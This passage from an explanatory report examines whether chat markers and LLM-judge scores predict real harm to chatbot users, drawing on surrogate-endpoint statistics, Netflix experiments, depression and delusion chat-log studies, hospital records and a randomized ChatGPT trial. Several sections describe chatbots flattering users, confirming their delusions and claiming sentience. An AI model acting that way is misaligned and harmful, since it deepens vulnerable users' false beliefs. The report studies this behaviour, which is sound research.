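| Time to distant spread | 0.24 (0.01 to 0.56) | Could not be calculated |
| Survival without local recurrence or distant spread | 0.46 (0.22 to 0.67) | 0.51 |
| Survival without distant spread | 0.78 (0.59 to 0.89) | 0.80 |

Only survival without distant spread met the threshold, and the lower end of its interval falls below it. A new treatment would have to cut the rate of spread or death by about 20% before anyone could confidently predict longer survival, or cut relapses by 69% if it were judged by PSA relapse instead.

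The successful surrogate also had an advantage that no chat marker will have, because it counts deaths as well as spread and so includes part of the outcome it is meant to predict. Spread alone scored only 0.24, although that figure comes from a somewhat different set of trials.

Even this surrogate did not work for every kind of treatment. In trials that tested hormone therapy alongside radiotherapy, its R-squared was 0.96. In trials that tested how to give the radiotherapy (the dose, the schedule or the area treated), it was 0.31, and the relationship was in the wrong direction. The second estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 0 to 0.79, but the overall figure of 0.78 is still not a sound basis for judging a new radiation schedule.

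PSA relapse predicts what happens to patients but not how treatments affect survival. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* (Roy, Romero and colleagues, 2023) used individual records for 10,741 men in 11 trials. Men who relapsed within four years later died at 1.5 to 2.5 times the rate of other men. Higher doses of radiation cut the rate of relapse by 29% but barely changed the death rate (hazard ratio 0.98). Across the trials, the R-squared between treatment effects on time to relapse and effects on survival was 0.16. Counting deaths from any cause as relapses raised it to 0.56, still below the threshold of 0.7 that this team had also set in advance.

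### The surrogate index and Netflix's tests

Software companies have far more trials than doctors do. They routinely run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a changed version of a product and compare them with everyone else. Each test can serve as one point on the graph. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 such tests a year. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, but companies want to know what happens over months, so they need surrogates too.

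*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a popular solution from economics, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. An analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome from the early measurements, using data on people for whom both are known. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups. In a job-training experiment in California, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from using the nine-year data directly.

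A chatbot developer could use one follow-up study to build the model for every later test. The developer might follow several thousand users for a year, learn to predict harm from a dozen markers, and then score each new version of the chatbot by its predicted harm. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the conditions for this to work. The new experiment must assign people at random, the early measurements must capture the intervention's whole effect on the outcome, as in Prentice's key condition, and the link between measurements and outcome must be the same for people in the follow-up study and people in the new experiment.

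Hidden common causes of the marker and the outcome, such as a user's distress, can make the index overstate long-term effects and can even produce the surrogate paradox (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, estimates based on ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop's participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments where possible.

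Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked how well a surrogate index worked on 200 past tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, covering 1,098 test groups. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each change's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The two matched about 95% of the time on whether there was a statistically significant effect and in which direction. If Netflix had launched every change with a significantly positive prediction, the 63-day results would have justified 79% of its launches and shown none to be significantly harmful. It would also have launched 65% of the changes worth launching.

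The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have matched that share. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index gave a non-significant answer for about 86.5% of the test groups, 7.5 percentage points more than the 63-day results did, so agreement should be at most 92.5%.

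The bigger difficulty in applying this result to chat markers is that Netflix predicted a measure from an early reading of the same measure. The outcome was a daily average over 63 days, and the prediction used the first 14 of those days. Workshop participants agreed that such early readings are hard to beat but can predict poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, as most serious harm to chatbot users is.

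Participants also thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, though there is little public evidence on this. They named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook once removed some of its safeguards against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A chatbot that agrees with everything its users believe might also increase activity at first and reduce it later, which is a reason not to rely on the general rule.

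Netflix has also learned a surrogate directly from experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how its analysts used 123 past tests to justify a new short-term measure, which the company then computed for 257 tests. The analysts chose those 123 because they resembled the future tests they wanted to judge. This work concerns how much people use Netflix, so it shows that a company can assemble such a collection of tests, but not that a marker of harm would predict real-world harm.

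### How noise hides a good marker or flatters a bad one

Schultzberg asks when a company can skip the A/B test and release a change to an AI product based on better results in an "eval", a set of test tasks that an LLM judge scores. In the paper's main example, a customer-support agent, the eval measures how many sampled replies correctly resolve the customer's problem. The outcome is how many real problems the agent resolves without a human taking over or the customer coming back within a week.

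Suppose the true trial-level R-squared is 0.6. Across past changes, the true effects on the eval have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (a variance of 4), and the true effects on the outcome have a standard deviation of 0.3 points (a variance of 0.09). A company sees only estimates of these effects. Each eval has a standard error of 1 point, which adds 1 to the first variance, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, which adds 0.09 to the second. If the two errors are unrelated, they don't change the covariance between the effects, and the square of that covariance is 0.6 × 4 × 0.09, or 0.216.

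observed R-squared = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

corrected R-squared = 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

The correction subtracts the known noise from each variance before dividing. Without it, a company would wrongly conclude that its eval was nearly useless. The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimate remains uncertain. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measures, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

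This approach assumes that errors in the marker estimates are unrelated to errors in the outcome estimates, which is plausible when the eval uses a separate set of tasks. But chat markers and outcomes usually come from the same users. If chance assigns a few more distressed users to one version, that version will have more flags and more harm, even if the two versions are identical. Sigerson and colleagues point out that analysts can see this by shuffling users into fake experiments. The true effects are then all zero, but the estimated effects on two related measures still correlate across experiments. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 0.98.

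Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy that would suit chat markers well. Analysts can randomly split the users in each experiment in half, then estimate the effect on the marker from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. Both halves have the same true effects, but their errors are independent. The drawback is that each estimate uses half as many people.

### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing

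Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to decide which changes need an A/B test. The company first sets the highest risk it will accept, say 10%, that a released change fails to improve the outcome. It releases a change without a test if the eval gain is large enough to keep the risk below that level. It rejects a change if the eval loss is large enough to keep the chance of a real improvement below the same level. It tests everything in between. The cut-off for release is a surrogate threshold effect. The table shows the rule applied to the support agent, assuming that the company knows the true relationship between the eval and the outcome.

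| True R-squared | Eval gain needed for release | Released untested | Rejected untested | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent surrogate, companies must test more than half of their changes. They must also estimate the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome, which adds risk. When Schultzberg set a 5% limit on the chance of getting a change's direction wrong, the estimated rule exceeded it in 20% of simulations with 100 past changes, 13% with 200 and 6% with 400. The rule doesn't limit the size of the harm, so a slight worsening counts the same as a disastrous one. That may be tolerable for support tickets, but it would be a poor way to handle suicides.

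Analysts must estimate the relationship between the eval and the outcome from past changes of the same kind as the new one. In one of Schultzberg's examples, two kinds of change each have an R-squared of zero, but one kind scores higher on average on both the eval and the outcome, so pooling them produces an R-squared of 0.81. In another, the R-squared is 0.72 for one kind, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two pooled. Applying the pooled rule to the kind with the weaker relationship leads to bad releases 10.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Analysts therefore have to define the kinds before they look at the results. Once a company stops testing the changes it releases, it can no longer check whether the relationship still holds.

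Schultzberg tried the procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. An LLM judge rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The effects on ratings and clicks were both measured fairly precisely, so noise should have reduced the R-squared by only about a third. Even after correcting for noise, the R-squared was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on the 100-point scale to skip an A/B test, so every change needed one.

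This is a good demonstration that the rule does not act on a useless score, but it is weak evidence about LLM judges in general. The judge scored how informative each headline was, while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done much better.

### When the judge reads one version differently

All the noise described so far averages out as the sample grows, but the error from a judge that is more accurate on one version than on the other does not. In Schultzberg's example, a new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar. It correctly fails 95% of bad replies from both.

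old version's score = 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version's score = 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Scoring more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge had been equally accurate on both versions, it would have reported a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

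The judge's errors can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose 8% of conversations are distorting under both the old and the new model, about the share of relationship and lifestyle conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated moderate or severe. The judge's specificity is 99% for both models, but its sensitivity falls from 90% for the old model to 80% for the new one, because the new model confirms users' false beliefs in subtler language.

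| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting conversations that the judge flags | 0.90 × 8% = 7.20% | 0.80 × 8% = 6.40% |
| Harmless conversations that the judge flags | 0.01 × 92% = 0.92% | 0.01 × 92% = 0.92% |
| Flag rate | 8.1% | 7.3% |

The developer would see the flag rate fall by a tenth even though nothing had changed for users. A sample of 10,000 conversations per model would be enough to make that fall statistically significant.

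Small differences in specificity matter more for rarer markers. If only 0.1% of conversations are distorting, a rise in specificity from 99.0% to 99.1% on the new model would lower the flag rate by 0.10 percentage points, more than eliminating every distorting conversation would.

People can detect the problem by labelling conversations from both versions and calculating the judge's error rates separately for each. If they know only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, Schultzberg's formula shows that an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2. The eval therefore gives almost no information about which version is better. Language models tend to rate their own writing more highly, which is one known cause of uneven judging. A developer that uses one of its own models as the judge should therefore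 check whether the judge is more lenient towards the versions that most resemble it.

### What a developer would need

To show trial-level surrogacy for a chat marker, a developer would need dozens or hundreds of comparable changes, each tested on randomly assigned users, with harm measured independently of the chat. The prostate-cancer result used 26 trials, and its interval still ran from 0.59 to 0.89. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts need at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components. Even when there are too few long experiments to build a surrogate, they can still show that an existing one is failing.

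Most of the effort would go into measuring the harm. Suppose updates typically change the rate of harm by a tenth, and the developer wants the noise in each test to be no larger than that change, as in the support-agent example. If a share p of users come to harm, each version needs about 200 × (1 − p) / p users. The rates in the table are invented except for the second, which comes from the example with halved flags.

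| Harm | Share of users affected | Users per version | Users followed up in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief that lasts a month | 5% | 3,800 | 760,000 |
| The harm in the earlier example | 1.3% | 15,200 | 3 million |
| A hospital admission | 0.01% | 2 million | 400 million |

Large chatbots have enough users for any row in the table, but no data on those users' outcomes. Even the least demanding option, interviewing 760,000 people about their beliefs, would be a very large undertaking.

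The changes tested would also have to be comparable. Developers can revise a safety prompt much more often than they can train a new model, so they could collect enough tests of prompts long before they had enough tests of new models. But a new model differs from its predecessor in many more ways than a revised prompt does, so it is more likely to affect users in ways the marker misses.

A developer's existing records would probably be a biased sample, because companies usually give users only versions that have already passed internal checks. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a log that contained only changes with above-average eval scores made a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 1. A correction exists, but it requires knowing exactly what the earlier check was. Sigerson and colleagues observe that companies also end tests early when a change is obviously bad. Companies therefore know less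 about how surrogates behave when outcomes get worse, and those are the cases that matter most for a marker of harm.

No AI developer appears to have published such a collection of experiments for harm to users. The nearest equivalents measure business results. They include Netflix's tests and some recent work, cited by Schultzberg, that compares judges' scores with business outcomes across versions of an AI product. OpenAI's reported cut of 65% to 80% in undesirable replies gives the change in the marker for one point on the graph, but not the change in harm.

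## Do people whose chats carry the markers fare worse?

Without experiments that link chat markers to harm, researchers have studied whether, in ordinary use, people whose chats carry the markers are worse off than other people. Nearly all of this work dates from 2026. None of these studies changed what a chatbot did, so any association they find could arise in three ways. The chat may harm the user. A user who is already unwell may write differently and so draw different replies. Or something outside the chat, such as losing a job, may affect both the user's health and how they use the chatbot.

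### Depression scores and 187,093 conversations

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people in the US, UK and Canada. Participants exported their own chat histories and consented to share them with the researchers, a method called data donation. They also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often they had experienced eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual cut-off for at least moderate symptoms, though a high score is not a diagnosis. A quarter of the participants (195) scored 10 or more.

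The table shows the average for each group. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the conversations, and Sehgal and colleagues describe its labels as exploratory and unvalidated. The support-seeking figures come from a sample that over-represents health conversations.

| Marker | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% |
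| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Health exchanges in which ChatGPT recommended a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% |
| ChatGPT's score for uncritical agreement | 1.42 | 1.58 |

The clearest differences are in what users wrote and when. Some of these markers nearly repeat questions on the questionnaire, which asks about trouble sleeping and feeling like a failure. Someone who tells a chatbot at 3 a.m. that they are worthless has nearly answered both. This overlap may make the markers reasonable signs of depression, but it would also lead us to expect an association even if the chats had no effect on anyone.

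Participants had used ChatGPT in a median of 13 different months, and the PHQ-8 covers only two weeks, so most of the chats came before the symptoms it measured. But nobody had measured participants' depression when their chat histories began, so someone who had been depressed for three years would look the same as someone who became depressed after a year of chatting. When Sehgal and colleagues used only the last 90 days of conversations, the differences between the groups were about the same size.

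The study's score for uncritical agreement is its closest match to Anthropic's measure of reality distortion, because it concerns whether the chatbot challenges the user. ChatGPT agreed uncritically slightly more often with the group that had more symptoms. Adjusting for topic, model, date and user characteristics shrank the gap from 0.16 points to 0.06, with a standard error of 0.07. A second measure, which combined agreement with flattery and enthusiasm, showed almost no gap before or after adjustment. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is generally no more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms, but that they have more of the kinds of conversation in which validation matters.

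That conclusion is plausible, but the data also fit a real difference. The 95% interval around the adjusted gap runs from about −0.07 to 0.19, which includes both zero and the full original gap. Adjusting for topic may also hide a difference that matters. If ChatGPT is more agreeable about relationships than about spreadsheets, and depressed users talk more about relationships, then they do hear more agreement, even if topic explains the difference.

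Even a firm finding of no difference would not show that sycophancy is harmless. Comparing users can reveal the effect of a behaviour only if some users get more of it than others. In a town where everyone smoked a pack a day, surveying residents would show no link between smoking and lung cancer. ChatGPT's agreeableness comes largely from its training and is probably similar for most users, so comparing model versions would be much more likely to reveal any harm.

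### How well the words predicted depression

Sehgal and colleagues also tried to use the language in participants' chats to identify those who scored 10 or more. Their best model, which counted users' words in categories such as anxiety and negation, had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.591. This means that, given one randomly chosen participant who scored 10 or more and one who scored lower, the model would correctly pick out the higher scorer about 59% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

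At its standard threshold, the model had a positive predictive value of 34% and a sensitivity of 49%. These figures imply that it flagged about 279 people, of whom 95 had a score of 10 or more, and missed another 100 with such scores. A quarter of all participants scored that high, so flagging 279 people at random would have found about 71 of them, 24 fewer than the model did. The model also wrongly flagged nearly a third of the people with lower scores.

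A single marker, support-seeking, might do slightly better than the word counts. If each group's support-seeking figures followed a bell curve with the same spread, the gap between the groups would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. This estimate is rough because the real figures are heavily skewed, but it suggests that the crude word list isn't the only reason for the weak result. Sehgal and colleagues consider their model too weak for screening. Predicting suicide would be even harder because it is far rarer than moderate depression.

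The study also leaves out many of the people who matter most. It recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who had done more than ten studies there and used ChatGPT at least once a week. It would have missed people in psychiatric wards, and those ashamed of their chats might not have donated them. The sample is far too small to study psychosis. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, we would expect fewer than one of the 766 participants to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

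### Nineteen people who had delusions

Researchers who study delusions have therefore started with people who have already had them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The participants came through a public survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists who had covered their stories. An LLM judge labelled every message using 28 codes, or message types, which served as the markers.

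In these logs, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot implied that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages, and attached grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. The study has no rates from unharmed users for comparison, and the researchers excluded any log without signs of delusion.

In public ChatGPT conversations, Akpinar and colleagues' detector flagged claims of consciousness in at most 0.2% of replies. By a crude comparison, the rate in the delusion logs is at least a hundred times higher. Part of the gap arises because the delusion study counted hints of emotion as well as outright claims. Part of it is circular, because about half of the 19 people had delusions that involved AI being sentient, and a chatbot that agreed with such a delusion would produce the marker almost by definition. The comparison is a reason to study claims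 of consciousness further as a marker, but it doesn't show how many users who see such claims come to harm.

The study did test whether the codes predicted how long the conversation continued afterwards. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that these behaviours may encourage excessive use, but recognise that excessive use could also lead to the behaviours.

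Conversation length is a poor stand-in for harm. A romantic exchange has no natural end, while a recipe request is over in two messages, so the codes may simply distinguish kinds of conversation. A long conversation can also be enjoyable or useful. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and a measure of length would show that death only as the end of a conversation.

### Who influences whom?

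Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people, drawn from the same support group and media contacts, to ask whether the chatbot was influencing the user or only echoing them. They had an LLM judge label each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not, then fitted a model that predicts the next label from the earlier ones. For a user's message, it looks like this:

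log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + 1.25 × C + 1.01 × U

C is a running tally of the chatbot's delusional messages, and U is the same tally for the user's. Each delusional message adds 1 to its tally, then loses half its weight in about 0.8 user turns if it came from the chatbot, or about 2.4 if it came from the user. For a typical participant with nothing delusional in the recent conversation, the model's estimated chance that the next message will be delusional is 5%. A single delusional reply from the chatbot, at full weight, raises that to about 15%.

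Users had a much larger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but their effect faded faster. Of the four influences, the chatbot's influence on itself lasted longest. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, the model fit the data much worse. They take this as evidence of a feedback loop in which each side reinforces the other.

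This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's confirmation affects users who are already talking about a delusion. It establishes the order of events from one message to the next, which the depression study could not do. But it shows only Granger causality, meaning that one series of events helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, that can happen without any real influence if something unmeasured, such as a change of subject, drives both series. If the conversation turns to secret messages for an hour and then to dinner, delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot will rise and fall together.

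Errors by the judge could create the same illusion. It missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages, and about a third of the messages it flagged were not delusional according to most human raters. When the judge misses a user's delusional message, the chatbot's reply can contain evidence of the user's belief that the label on the user's own message lacks. Suppose the user with the smart TV writes "the clicking started again", and the judge doesn't flag it. The chatbot replies that the neighbour is listening, and the user answers "I knew it". The model then attributes the user's answer to the chatbot's influence, although the user believed it all along and the chatbot only put it into words.

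The outcome measured here is also another message, so even a real influence might not last beyond the chat. Everyone in the sample had delusions, so the model can't show what happens to users who get the same encouragement and dismiss it. Mehta and colleagues write that the ideal study would deliberately vary the chatbot's behaviour, but that this would be unethical.

### A year with companion chatbots

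Following people over time makes it easier to see what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and invented companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The study did not score any chats, so it tests heavy use rather than a marker. Participants reported how much the chatbots were part of their daily lives, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They also completed a questionnaire about well-being, which was the outcome.

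None of the three measures of use at the start directly predicted well-being a year later, once the analysis accounted for well-being at the start and use at follow-up. The estimates were all between −0.03 and −0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, because they found an indirect association in which people who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to do so at follow-up, and heavy users at follow-up had lower well-being. For the measure of how central the chatbots were to daily life, the direct and indirect associations add up to about −0.06 standard deviations, which would be a small effect even if all of it were causal.

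The last step of that route also relies on answers from a single survey. Zhang and colleagues report that heavier chatbot users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They suggest that chatbots displace human company, but the follow-up survey would show the same pattern if people became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot.

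### What dropout can hide

About 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Some had presumably lost interest, but others may have been too unwell to reply. Losing the people who do worst makes harm look rarer than it is, but it usually doesn't hide a link between heavy use and harm unless the loss differs between heavy and light users.

In the invented example below, heavy users are twice as likely as light users to deteriorate badly. Among people who don't deteriorate, 40% answer the second survey. Light users who deteriorate also answer at a rate of 40%, because they still see friends and go to work. Heavy users who deteriorate have withdrawn from nearly everything, and only 15% of them answer.

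| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who deteriorate | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Deteriorated people who answer | 15 | 20 |
| Other people who answer | 360 | 380 |
| Deterioration among those who answer | 4% | 5% |

The survey would show heavy users doing slightly better. If the response rate among light users who deteriorated were also only 15%, the figures would be 4% and 1.9%, and the doubled risk would still be visible. Dropout can also exaggerate harm, for example if heavy users who are doing well delete the app and ignore the researchers' emails.

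Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout when they analysed how use changed over the year. The correction suggested that people who answered were more attached to their chatbots than otherwise similar people who didn't. But any such correction assumes things about the people who never replied that the survey answers can't confirm. The study does include some people who quit, since a quarter of those who replied had stopped using Character.AI.

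### Counting cases in hospital records

Hospital records avoid this problem because a clinician can record the harm whether or not the patient answers surveys. Studies of these records start with people who are ill, rather than with chats, and look back for chatbot use. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a study of nearly 54,000 patients who used the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found mentions for 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

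The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone treated and 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, but neither figure is the risk of using one. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so most patients' use never reached the notes. The 0.07% leaves out harm that nobody wrote down, and the total it is based on includes many people who never used a chatbot. The 30% is probably far too high, because a clinician is more likely to mention ChatGPT when it seems to be part of the problem. Even so, Petrova reports that 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms.

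Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in mentions over time, and the researchers emphasise that they have not shown that chatbots caused the harm. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients in his clinic after reading the news reports, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Both men could be right about what they have seen. If clinicians rarely ask about chatbots, their notes can contain few mentions of the problem whether it is common or rare.

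The American study behind the 61% figure that Dolan reported used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), it covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The 11 cases of delusions in the Danish data are about 0.02% of patients, which is in the same range. The Danish total is not comparable because it includes other kinds of harm. Neither percentage measures risk, since both hospitals would miss patients who never mentioned a chatbot.

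Unlike the delusion logs, the Vanderbilt study had a comparison group of 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no evidence of having used it. Of the patients who had used chatbots, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, against 29% of the comparison group. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them especially vulnerable.

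That may be true, but there are simpler explanations for the gap. People in a first episode tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more. Clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when an illness is new. To show that first-episode patients are more vulnerable, researchers would have to compare those who use chatbots with longer-term patients who use them just as much, and see which group fares worse. The percentages are also based on only 17 patients in one group and 8 in the other.

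The timing of the cases is similarly hard to interpret. Twenty-four of the 28 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have appeared after that date. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to read about "AI psychosis", so the excess can't be attributed to the model.

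Neither study could connect these harms to a marker, because the researchers worked from clinicians' notes, not the chats. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they have said to it. A note that "ChatGPT confirmed the patient's beliefs" may describe forty messages of encouragement or one polite reply that the patient took as proof.

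### Which explanation fits?

Much of the evidence fits the idea that people who are already unwell chat differently. In the depression study, the clearest differences were in the users' own writing. The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and had rarely caused new ones. This doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot, because an illness can make someone's chats more alarming and the chatbot's replies can then make the illness worse.

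Third factors are harder to assess because researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. In the depression study, adjusting for participants' characteristics barely changed the gap in night-time use, which stayed at about 4.5 percentage points. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia, shift work and caring for someone among the explanations they couldn't test. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis was attributed to a substance, with the chatbot among several influences on their behaviour and treatment. Researchers who had only the chat log would have seen a chatbot confirming delusions before a psychotic breakdown, but would not have known about the substance.

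Evidence that chats do harm comes mainly from the order of events within conversations, as in Mehta and colleagues' model, and from cases in which the illness seemed to begin during chatbot use. *You're Not Crazy* describes one such case of new psychosis. It suggests watching for the combination of a sycophantic chatbot and a user who is immersed in it and treats it as a kind of god. These are reasonable candidate markers, but one case can't show how often the same combination does no harm.

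A very strong association wouldn't show that the chatbot caused harm either. Suppose that out of a million users, 10,000 are already becoming psychotic. The chatbot confirms a delusion for 30% of them, and the marker falsely flags a confirmation for 1% of everyone else. Of those becoming psychotic, 5% end up in hospital, compared with 0.01% of the others. The table shows what a researcher would find if the confirmations had no effect, and if they raised the risk of hospitalization from 5% to 7% for users who were becoming psychotic.

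| | Confirmation does nothing | Confirmation adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions among 12,900 flagged users | 151 (1.2%) | 211 (1.6%) |
| Admissions among 987,100 unflagged users | 448 (0.05%) | 448 (0.05%) |
| Risk for flagged users relative to unflagged | 26 times | 36 times |
| Admissions that a model without confirmations would prevent | 0 | 60 |

The ratio alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it also depends on how many users were already ill and how ill they were. Comparing only people who were becoming psychotic would distinguish them, giving 5% against 5% in the first case and 7% against 5% in the second.

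That comparison requires knowing how ill people were before the chatbot replied. People in a first episode, who made up most of the Vanderbilt cases, are the least likely to have medical records that show this. Their older chats might show it, if researchers could get them. Teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Experiments such as the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI instead assign people at random to different kinds of chat, so that the groups start out equally well.

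## When an experiment changes the markers, do the outcomes follow?

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran OpenAI's classifiers for emotional content on 398,707 conversations from ordinary use. Most of the classifiers flagged voice chats 3 to 10 times as often as text chats. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice for four weeks, voice users did not show clearly more emotional cues than text users, and the chatbot's own replies set off the classifiers more often in text. Phang and colleagues think voice chats were more emotional in ordinary use because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

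Random assignment means that people don't choose which version of the AI they use, so a later difference in outcomes must come from the version they got or from chance. An experiment can therefore show whether outcomes change when the marker is changed, which logs can't. It doesn't prove that the effect came through the marker, because the versions may differ in other ways too.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

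The voice experiment was part of a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to a daily personal topic (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), a daily practical topic (such as budgeting) or no set topic. The 981 people who finished were in nine groups of about 109. Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

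The assignments changed the markers. Personal topics produced more emotional cues from both the user and the chatbot. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues from the chatbot than the neutral voice did, but users' own cues didn't clearly increase.

The outcomes didn't follow the markers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) says the trial's updated report finds no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any measured outcome. Phang and colleagues' 2025 account had reported some differences. For example, voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjustment for how long each person used the chatbot. But the assigned version may have changed how long people used it, so this adjustment gives up some of the protection that random assignment provides.

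However, the people who used ChatGPT most reported less contact with others, more dependence and more problematic use. As Li and colleagues point out, nobody assigned the amount of use, so this association has the same weakness as one found in logs. People who had less contact with others at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more, which suggests that some of the isolation preceded the heavy use.

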